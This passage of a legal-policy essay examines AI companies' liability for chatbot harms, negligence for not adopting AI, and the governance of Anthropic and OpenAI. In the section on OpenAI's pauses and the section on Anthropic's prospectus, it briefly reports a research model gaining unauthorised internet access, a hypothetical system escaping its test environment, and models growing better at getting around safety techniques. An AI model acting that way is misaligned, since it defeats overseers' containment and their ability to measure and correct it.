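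**Misuse by other people.** The law rarely requires anyone to prevent a stranger's crime. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, saying that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. In response to a suit over the shooting, OpenAI said it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has also had to argue that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

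Families of those killed and injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have a stronger argument about what OpenAI knew. They allege that the company failed to tell the authorities after flagging the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). If liability depends on knowledge, a company that monitors its users closely takes on more risk than one that doesn't look, because it learns more. Courts could avoid this by asking what a careful company would have found.

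Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment, the claim people bring against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. One incident can also harm both the user and someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Their deaths led to separate suits, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the suit over his death while the suit over hers went ahead, according to Daily Journal (2026).

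**Purely economic loss.** Negligence law usually does not compensate people who lose money without any injury or property damage. Goldman's *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"* (2024) describes a ruling that relied partly on this rule to reject school districts' claims that social media had drained their counseling budgets. Later that year, a federal judge let parts of similar claims proceed. Businesses that buy AI are expected to protect themselves by contract, but vendors usually limit what they will pay. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike said their contract capped its liability at a few million dollars.

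Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". No company could pay damages on that scale. Liability beyond a company's assets gives it no further reason to take care, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem.

**Harm that appears years later.** Most states give an injured person a few years to sue, often counted from when she discovers the injury. Some also bar product claims a fixed time after the sale, such as 12 years in Florida, even if no one could have discovered the harm sooner. By the time the harm appears, the company may have retired the model and deleted the conversations.

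### Europe's new rules

The European Union's new *Product Liability Directive* (Directive 2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The injured person does not have to prove carelessness. She has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, and the directive makes each easier to establish:

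- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses.
- It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, once she shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

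Compensation covers destroyed personal data and medically recognized psychological harm, which matters for chatbots. Companies cannot use contracts to avoid liability to injured people, and national laws can no longer cap the total liability. Victims normally lose their right to compensation after ten years, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear.

A company can avoid liability if no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge when it released the product, though member states may remove this defense in some cases. A company therefore cannot use the defense for a defect that a test it skipped would have found. If Larkfield sold its assistant in France, the family would not need to prove that the company had rushed the release.

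The directive affects the clinic much less. A business that only uses an AI system is not liable under the directive, but one that substantially modifies the system counts as its maker. The directive also does not cover purely economic loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive to make negligence claims easier, including claims against users, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

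### Bills in the United States

American bills would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let injured people, states and the federal government sue their developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers whose tools are used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if they publish detailed information about their models and have not been reckless. Larkfield might not qualify for that protection, because its assistant answers patients directly.

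Federal law can preempt, or override, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't abolish state tort law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, which could weaken suits like the ones over Tumbler Ridge. None of these proposals appears to have become law by December 2026.

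Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed or used an AI system from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Another California law sets safety requirements for companion chatbots and lets people sue if they are hurt by an operator's violation. According to 快科技, a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could bring it back.

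### Whether rushed testing has counted as the fault

Families have accused OpenAI of rushing its safety tests, but no court is known to have found that it did. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to launch it on 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event. It also alleges that OpenAI tested the model mainly on single questions, although Adam's conversations were long. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

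Racing to release AI is not a legal wrong in itself. Three suits announced on the same day in October 2026 allege familiar wrongs, including negligence, product liability and wrongful death, although a lawyer in two of them said that "the AI arms race must be stopped", according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Part of the states' complaint about testing is that OpenAI misdescribed it.

Evidence of a rushed launch can still help prove an ordinary claim. In a negligence claim, skipping a test that a careful company would have run can be the breach. In a design claim, the Raines have to show that the product was defective, no matter how long the company tested it. Many courts refuse to treat a failure to test as a separate wrong, because skipping a test injures nobody unless the test would have revealed the danger. The Raines would therefore have to show that the missing weeks of testing would probably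 have exposed the problem and led OpenAI to fix it.

Delta's suit against CrowdStrike avoids this difficulty. Delta alleges that installing the update on a single computer would have crashed that computer, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge relied on that claim when she let most of the case proceed. AI failures are usually harder to reproduce. If Larkfield's assistant misjudges one feverish baby in 5,000, even a good six-month test might have missed the mistake.

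Outside AI, the closest precedent is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), over a Ford Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire in a collision. The California appeals court called the Pinto "a rush project" in which styling had come before engineering. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeals court upheld that sum mainly because Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the tank was dangerous and put off cheap fixes to save money. By the same reasoning, the safety memo would hurt Larkfield more in court than the sales team's warning about a rival would.

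## Negligence claims for not using AI

Suppose a clinic decides not to buy Larkfield's assistant, and a nurse misses a case of meningitis that the assistant would have caught. To win a negligence claim, the patient must persuade a court that a reasonably careful clinic would have used the software. Courts have accepted similar arguments about older technology, though seldom against doctors.

### Radios and eye tests

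In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for the loss of two coal barges because its tugs lacked properly working radios. The *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing barges north from Virginia in March 1928 when a gale struck off New Jersey. Radio weather reports the day before had persuaded other captains to shelter behind the Delaware breakwater. The owner had not supplied radios, and the two captains' own sets did not work properly. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so its customs could not settle how much care the law required.

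The case is weaker support for a duty to buy untried technology than Hand's sentence suggests. He noted that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, but many captains brought their own. At trial, a captain estimated that 90% of the tugs working that coast had good sets (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1931). The owner had failed to provide and maintain something that most tugs already carried. The captains of both tugs also admitted that they would probably have taken shelter if they had heard the weather reports, and few patients will have such clear evidence of causation.

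The leading medical case, *Helling v. Carey* (1974), went further. Barbara Helling had been seeing the same eye doctors since 1959, but they first measured the pressure in her eyes in October 1968, when she was 32. They found glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. One of them thought she had probably had it for at least ten years, and she had already lost most of her sight. Experts on both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington held the doctors negligent anyway, without leaving the question to a jury, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

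Three judges agreed with the result but were uneasy about blaming doctors who had followed their profession's rules, and thought the decision came close to liability without fault. The state's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute meant to restore the old standard. But legislators had changed one word of the bill, from the skill other doctors "practiced" to the skill they "possessed". In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the same court relied on that change to hold that the "limited" *Helling* rule had survived. Both cases concerned cheap, safe and reliable tests, and few AI tools are all three.

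### The cost comparison for an AI tool

The Hand formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* compares a precaution's cost with the expected harm. Applied to *Helling*, it weighs against the doctors. If blindness is a $2 million loss, a risk of one in 25,000 is an expected loss of $80 per patient, so a reliable test costing less than $80 was worth giving. The *Helling* court did not make this calculation.

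In a hypothetical example, a large hospital does brain scans on 10,000 patients a year, and its radiologists miss 20 bleeds. An AI tool would catch ten of those. One in ten missed bleeds causes a lasting injury, valued at $2 million. The tool costs $300,000 a year and raises 500 false alarms, each of which costs $400 in radiologists' time and repeat scans.

| Per year | Large hospital | Large hospital whose radiologists grow careless | Small hospital (1,000 scans) |
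|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bleeds missed with the tool | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Injuries prevented | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss without the tool (P × L) | $2,000,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of the tool (B) | $500,000 | $500,000 | $320,000 |
| Is it careless not to buy the tool? | Yes | No | No |

In the middle column, radiologists come to trust the tool and look less closely at scans it has passed. They miss eight bleeds they would have caught before, so the tool prevents only two misses overall. A hospital can't be sure of this number until it has used the tool for a while. The small hospital pays the same license fee as the large one for a tenth of the benefit. Similarly, Hand said no general rule could fix when a barge attendant must stay aboard, because the danger changed with the weather and harbor traffic.

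A careless hospital is liable only if the missing tool would have made a difference to the patient who is suing. The tool catches half of the missed bleeds, so the statistics alone show a 50% chance that it would have caught hers, just short of "more likely than not". Because hospitals keep scans, her expert could run the version sold at the time, if it still exists, on her own scan and see whether it finds the bleed. She would also have to show that earlier treatment would have helped.

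### What doctors owe their patients

A patient suing a doctor has a harder case than the barge owner had against the tugs. Most defendants can offer custom only as evidence that they were careful, but American courts traditionally held that a doctor who did what other doctors ordinarily did was not negligent. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) describes this as a unique privilege that let professionals set their own legal standard.

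In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law often influence courts, approved a different standard, which defines reasonable medical care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent" among similar providers in similar circumstances. According to *Regarded as Competent*, a paper on the new standard, custom is now evidence of what doctors owe their patients but no longer defines it. Courts may also consider the state of medical knowledge and the treatments available at the time. Epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025), a summary for doctors, adds that juries may override customs that fall short of modern standards, and that each state will decide how much of the new standard to adopt.

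The change gives a patient some room, though probably not much, to argue that her doctors should have adopted AI sooner. Her expert has to testify that other doctors would regard working without the tool as incompetent, and few radiologists will say that while most of them still work without it. Many states also protect a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority, so working without AI could stay lawful for some time after most of the profession has adopted it.

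Hospitals may be easier to sue than individual doctors for not using AI. A radiologist cannot use software that her hospital never bought, and the hospital can be liable for its own decisions as well as for its employees' mistakes.

English law resembles the American compromise. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did, and under *Bolitho* (1997) that opinion must also have a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, notes that English courts have been willing to question doctors' failure to use available diagnostic technology, but cites no case in which a court has held a clinician negligent for not using AI.

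*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, calls failing to use AI "not yet negligent" because its use is not yet customary. It also mentions the first negligence claims against England's National Health Service in which AI may have played a part. Those claims concern patients whose care involved AI, not patients treated without it.

### Is better accuracy enough?

Berz argues that a tool's accuracy alone can never oblige a doctor to use it. In her view, the duty arises only when three conditions are met:

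1. Regulators have approved the tool.
2. A trusted institution has endorsed it for that use. In England this would usually be the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments work and are worth their cost.
3. Doctors can find out what the tool is for, what data its makers trained it on and where it performs badly.

A doctor who then works without the tool has to explain why. She might say that it was unavailable, the patient was unlike those it was designed for, or the patient refused it. A vague dislike of AI would not be enough. She can also have a duty to follow a particular recommendation, but only if she can understand in clinical terms why the tool made it.

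Berz gives several reasons for these conditions. Developers often measure accuracy on data that differ from those of a hospital's own patients, and she cites research in which AI models in hospitals failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. A tool that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor being sued. It may also help most patients while doing worse for people with rare conditions or from minorities that the training data barely covered. Adopting AI is also slow, since the National Health Service lists 29 compliance steps and considers 20 of them legally necessary.

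The argument about individual doctors is the least convincing of these when the defendant is a hospital. A hospital buys software for all its radiologists, so their average performance is what matters, and the hospital can measure it. The demand for an explanation of each recommendation is also questionable, because doctors prescribe drugs without knowing every detail of how they work. Berz replies that drugs, unlike AI tools, have passed trials against clear standards. But that is a reason to want better trials of AI tools, and a tool that passed them might deserve a doctor's trust even if nobody could explain its answers.

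In 2019 Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau predicted the opposite, and Berz quotes them. They wrote that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, "malpractice law will require the use of the superior technology" in some areas of medicine. They worried that doctors would then defer to the machines and lose the skills needed to notice the machines' mistakes.

Evidence for the first half of their prediction is growing. In one study that Berz cites, groups of AI models diagnosed realistic written cases more accurately than 85% of doctors, and groups that combined people and AI did even better. The two sides disagree mainly about whether courts will act on such evidence or wait for an institution to endorse a tool. *Helling* shows that a court can act first, but few courts have followed it in more than fifty years. Berz's account is therefore the better guide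 to the next few years. It also allows for a later duty to use AI, since she expects AI that is optional today to become part of ordinary competence in time.

### What mock jurors think

American juries decide many of these questions, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge doctors who use AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, and her doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

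Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table gives the average ratings from the American samples, after each team excluded people who failed its checks. A higher rating means the doctor is less likely to be blamed.

| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
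| Standard dose | Accepts it | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Unusual dose | Accepts it | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects it and gives the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects it and gives the unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In both years, people judged most harshly the doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice. In 2020 they rated the doctor who followed the AI's unusual advice slightly above the one who ignored it and gave the usual dose, although traditional malpractice law would protect only the second. By 2023 that gap had almost closed, and the penalty for rejecting standard advice had fallen from 1.9 points to 0.7. The two studies worded the question differently, so attitudes may have changed less than these figures suggest.

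Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors were more lenient than the American public and thought it was as reasonable to accept the AI's unusual advice as its standard advice.

In all these stories, the hospital already had the AI. Both teams note that their results do not show whether a hospital is safer with AI or without it.

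An experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues comes closer, because one of its groups heard nothing about AI. More than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and one who had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for the brain bleed:

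- When the story did not mention AI, 56% sided with the patient.
- When the AI had missed the bleed too, 50% did.
- When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, nearly 75% did.
- When the AI had missed the bleed and participants also learned how often its all-clear results were wrong, about a third did.

A useful AI tool can lower a hospital's legal exposure by reducing the number of bleeds that radiologists miss, even though it lets patients show that a radiologist overruled it. Suppose every patient with a missed bleed sues the invented large hospital, and her chance of winning equals the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient. Without the tool, the hospital misses 20 bleeds and loses about 11 cases. With it, even if radiologists wrongly dismiss three of its ten correct warnings, the hospital misses 13 bleeds and loses about seven cases.

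Bernstein's team later found that mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist for disagreeing with AI if the radiologist had looked at the scan twice. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% blamed a radiologist who looked only once, after the AI had flagged the scan, while 53% blamed one who looked twice. Looking twice takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

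No participants in these experiments were told that a hospital could have bought an AI tool and had decided not to, which is what a patient suing over non-use would argue. The 56% figure may understate her chances, because the participants behind it had no reason to think that a tool existed. Real jurors would also hear experts from both sides, and most malpractice claims settle before trial.

### Users, not developers

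Businesses outside medicine may face this kind of claim sooner because, unlike doctors, they never had the privilege of setting their own standard of care. If inexpensive, well-tested AI could warn truck drivers that they were falling asleep, the family of someone killed by a dozing driver could rely directly on *The T.J. Hooper*. Proving that its competitors had no such system either would not help the trucking company much.

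A company can adopt AI slowly without injuring anyone to whom it owes a duty of care. A retailer that forecasts its sales badly loses money, but its shareholders are very unlikely to win a suit over the loss. Slow adopters can be liable for negligence only where somebody was relying on them for safety, as patients, passengers and other drivers do.

The claim also gives a developer no legal reason to release a product sooner. Hand wrote about "available" devices, and a clinic is not negligent for failing to buy a product that is not yet on sale. If Larkfield spends six more months testing its assistant, a patient whom the assistant would have helped in that time has no claim against the clinic or against Larkfield, which had no duty to sell it.

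Fear of such suits could still make clinics keener to buy Larkfield's assistant, which would make an early launch more profitable. But under Berz's conditions, clinics would have little to fear until regulators had approved the assistant, an institution like NICE had endorsed it and Larkfield had disclosed where it performed badly. The six months of tests on children's messages would help Larkfield meet those conditions, so launching without the tests could delay the point at which clinics felt obliged to buy.

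## Company structures meant to let a board put safety first

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, and at each company a separate body with a public mission chooses most or all of the directors. These arrangements reduce a board's legal risk when it openly puts safety first. They do much less to constrain a board that neglects safety, and they give people injured by the company's AI no new right to sue.

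### What public benefit status changes

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can protect the public if they can connect doing so to shareholders' long-term interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of such corporations to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefits named in its charter.

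The statute doesn't assign weights to the three interests. Under section 365, a director meets her duty to balance them if her decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the charter provides otherwise, an unconflicted director who fails to balance them has not acted disloyally or in bad faith for the purposes of an exculpation clause. If the company has such a clause, she owes no damages for that failure, even if a court thinks she got the balance badly wrong.

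Suppose Larkfield were a public benefit corporation whose charter named children's health as its public benefit. The second invented board, whose chair declared that the company owed more to children than to its shareholders, would face much less legal risk, because weighing children's interests would be part of the directors' duties. The directors would still have been careless not to ask for the sales forecast, since they could not balance shareholders' interests without knowing what the delay would cost. The exculpation clause would cover that carelessness.

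Section 365 would give the same protection to a board that read the safety memo, considered the children's interests and launched anyway. It gives directors wide latitude in how they balance competing interests, as long as they do so honestly, even if they favor profit.

Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people whom the company affects, so the feverish baby's parents could not sue Larkfield's directors for giving her interests too little weight. Section 367 requires the shareholders who sue to own at least 2% of the company between them. At a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At a company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so going public makes such a suit far easier to bring. Ten investors with $200,000 of shares each could accuse the board of neglecting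 safety, and a hedge fund with $2 million of shares could accuse it of neglecting profit. A court would judge either claim by the test in section 365, which is lenient to directors.

Public benefit corporation status changes directors' duties most when a company is for sale. Directors who have decided to sell an ordinary company for cash generally have to get the best price they can, under the *Revlon* rule. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, Vice Chancellor Cook of Delaware's Court of Chancery held on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, that this rule does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation, and he dismissed all the claims against them. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains that he thought a duty to consider price alone was inconsistent with an express duty to balance competing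 interests.

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He thinks Musk's very high offer would have obliged Twitter's directors to sell even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. Gadinis may overstate how little choice the directors had, because Delaware boards that have not put the company up for sale can often refuse a bid. Once a sale is under way, though, the directors of an AI company could now turn down the highest bidder because they thought it would be reckless with the company's models.

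Public benefit corporations must also report to their shareholders at least every two years on how well they have promoted the public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, and outside certification is optional. Experts told the Associated Press that this kind of arrangement gives Anthropic wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. Investors could still sue over a false report, for example if a listed company claimed to have run every planned safety test when it had skipped a third of them.

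Shareholders can also vote to give up benefit corporation status. Since 2020 Delaware has required only an ordinary majority for this. The AI developer xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, was a benefit corporation under Nevada law but had dropped the status by May 2024.

### Anthropic's trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. The board has since grown to seven seats. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees first became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined.

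That majority did not last long in practice. On 7 October 2026 the trust had four of the seven seats, but one was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the web forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous loops (2026), reports that it had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Three of the six sitting directors were the trust's. The other three were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister and company president Daniela Amodei, and an investors' representative. The chief executive could break a tie, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted him even if they had all agreed.

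Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes the structure after the sale. The trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on everything shareholders generally decide, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees who are not co-founders get shares that vote on only a few matters.

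People who buy Anthropic's ordinary shares cannot replace any director if the founders and the trust object. This removes the kind of pressure that Starboard put on Tripadvisor, and probably matters more than any change in directors' duties.

But much of the control that shareholders lost went to the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trustees look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Loops criticizes the fact that the trust's own rules were not public in October, and presumes that those rules let a large majority of shareholders dissolve it.

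The trustees choose directors and have a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but they do not decide whether to release a model. They probably couldn't sue over the balance either. The trust held one share when loops described it, and that class of share has no economic rights, so the trust is unlikely to meet either threshold in section 367. If the trustees think the board is being reckless, they have to replace the directors they chose and hope the new ones act differently.

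### OpenAI's foundation

When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which at first held about 26% of the new public benefit corporation that runs the business. Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation appoints all of the corporation's directors and can remove them.

Safety decisions can go to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, did not join the company's board. The committee's main strength is its separation from the company, since nearly all of the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board when the structure began.

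OpenAI's charter goes further than section 365 by barring directors from considering shareholders' finances in safety and security matters. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, may weigh lost revenue against a danger to the public.

| | Ordinary Delaware company | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most directors | Shareholders | The trust | The foundation |
| What directors may weigh on a safety question | Anything they can connect to shareholders' long-term value | Shareholders, affected people and the mission | Only the mission |
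| Shares needed to sue over how they weighed it | One | $2 million worth, or 2% if that is less | 2%, while it is unlisted |

The foundation's stake is well above the 2% threshold, so unlike Anthropic's trust, it could sue as well as dismiss directors. It seems very unlikely to do so while the same people sit on its board and the company's.

State officials may be more willing to act. Attorneys general supervise charities, and those of California and Delaware insisted that OpenAI's nonprofit keep control. In an April 2025 public letter, *Not for Private Gain*, which Weiss discusses, a group that included three Nobel laureates had asked both to block the original plan. The officials' negotiations with the company also produced the rules on safety. No shareholder or injured person had that much influence over OpenAI's governance.

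### Musk's suit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money when it was only a nonprofit, sued to enforce its mission. He accused OpenAI and Sam Altman of abandoning its charitable purpose for profit. A jury rejected his $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

The verdict is a poor guide to whether anyone can enforce a safety mission. It settles the dispute between Musk and the defendants unless an appeal changes the result, but a jury does not write an opinion for later courts to follow. The suit was also about OpenAI's move toward profit, so no one had to decide whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. Musk was an unusual plaintiff because he helped found the organization whose mission he wanted to enforce. Donors to a charity generally have to leave enforcement to the attorney general.

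A win for Musk would not have helped users much. It would have shown that a donor could hold a nonprofit to its promises, and Anthropic has never been a nonprofit.

### Profit caps and informal control

OpenAI used to cap investors' profits, partly to make them care less about profit. Weiss thinks such caps can backfire, because safety features often require investors to give up value today for a larger but uncertain gain later, and investors whose profits are capped are less willing to do that.

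Suppose an investor's stake in a start-up will be worth $90 million if the company launches its product now. If the company first spends a year building a safety feature, there is a 50% chance that customers will trust the product and her stake will be worth $240 million, and a 50% chance that a rival will take the market and her stake will be worth $20 million. Her stake would be worth $130 million on average with the feature, so she supports building it. If her stake is capped at $100 million, the good outcome is worth only $100 million to her, the average falls to $60 million, and she prefers to launch now.

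The example depends on waiting being the riskier choice for the investor. If launching now offered the even chance of $240 million or $20 million, and waiting offered a certain $90 million, the same cap would make her prefer to wait. A cap makes investors avoid risk to their own money, which helps the public only when launching early is also the riskier choice for investors. With AI that is sometimes true, since an early accident can ruin a small company, but a start-up that expects others to bear the harm may see launching early as less risky for its investors.

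Anthropic's founders have instead promised to donate 80% of their wealth. This shrinks their gains and losses in the same proportion, so, unlike a cap, it does not distort a choice between a certain sum and a gamble. They still prefer whichever option makes the shares worth more.

Caps also don't constrain investors who want something other than a return on their shares. Weiss notes that large technology companies often invest in AI start-ups to get early access to technology or to create customers for their own products. If a cloud company invests in a developer that then rents its servers, the cap doesn't limit the cloud company's profit from renting them out.

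He argues more broadly that formal rules do not eliminate informal control. The people in charge of the mission may hold every vote and still give way, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023, because the company would otherwise fail.

A mission board can be overruled even when a long-standing contract protects its authority. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the company's Israeli license. Boycotts, state divestments and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there, according to Fortune (2026).

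Weiss adds that even if nobody pressures the board, outsiders with no financial stake may care more about safety than the founders do but know less about the product. A director appointed by Anthropic's trust still relies on the company's staff for test results, much as Boeing's directors relied on its managers.

Weiss also worries that unusual structures drive away the capital and talent a company needs. That doesn't seem to have happened to Anthropic. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026 and that its shares rose on the first day. But few start-ups could impose such terms, and Weiss is partly concerned that regulators might require them of everyone.

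### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed its AI development twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November.

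No investor is known to have sued, or publicly threatened to sue, over either pause. A suit would have had almost no chance of succeeding, because OpenAI's charter required its directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests on such a question, and its investors held no publicly traded shares whose price could fall.

The pauses show less about OpenAI's structure than they seem to, because an ordinary board could have ordered them too. Larkfield's directors would not need a foundation to justify a twelve-day pause after one of the company's systems escaped its test environment. They would say that an escaped system could ruin the company, and a court would defer to that judgment.

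The short-term cost also seems to have been small. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter of 2026 compared with OpenAI, although most of both pauses fell within that quarter. Lost training time would affect later models more than that quarter's sales, so the full cost may take longer to appear. A six-month pause that kept a finished model off the market while rivals sold theirs would be a harder test. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test for public benefit corporations in general will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

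### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, the part of the filing meant for people thinking of buying shares, is unusually frank about danger. The company warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also warns that:

- its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work;
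- the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and its ability to measure their alignment may decline;
- no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic accident.

The warning about insurance describes the judgment-proof problem, which concerns potential victims as much as shareholders.

The filing also protects Anthropic against claims by its investors. Even under the strict rules for public offerings, buyers will have trouble arguing that they weren't warned about these dangers. The first page states that Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission, so a buyer could hardly claim to be surprised by a delay for safety. These warnings would not bind a person whom the AI injured.

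Anthropic promises investors much less about going slowly. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company would slow frontier development only together with the rest of the industry, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to improve AI. He thinks the filing plays down how much the company would give up for safety. This is one critic's reading, and companies have commercial reasons to sound ordinary when selling shares. But the market view would predict such a filing from a company whose directors have nearly complete legal freedom to wait.

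SpaceX, which took over xAI and raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, is a Texas corporation. The state's statutory business judgment rule protects its directors whether they deploy AI slowly or quickly. SpaceX has no separate body that chooses directors for the sake of safety.

Anthropic's finances will probably put pressure on its board when safety conflicts with sales. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company's amended filing showed third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and $895.4 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate, though Anthropic is growing quickly and will presumably pay over many years. If the board withdrew every model for three months for safety reasons, the company would lose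 about $17 billion in sales and still have to pay its computing suppliers.

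## Comparing the expected cost of delay with the expected cost of harm

A company can estimate the expected cost of a possible lawsuit by multiplying the chance that it will have to pay by the amount. By that measure, unsafe deployment exposes it to much larger legal costs than under-adoption. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so when the possible harm is very large, the profit from releasing early can still outweigh the threat of lawsuits.

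### Each kind of suit on one scale

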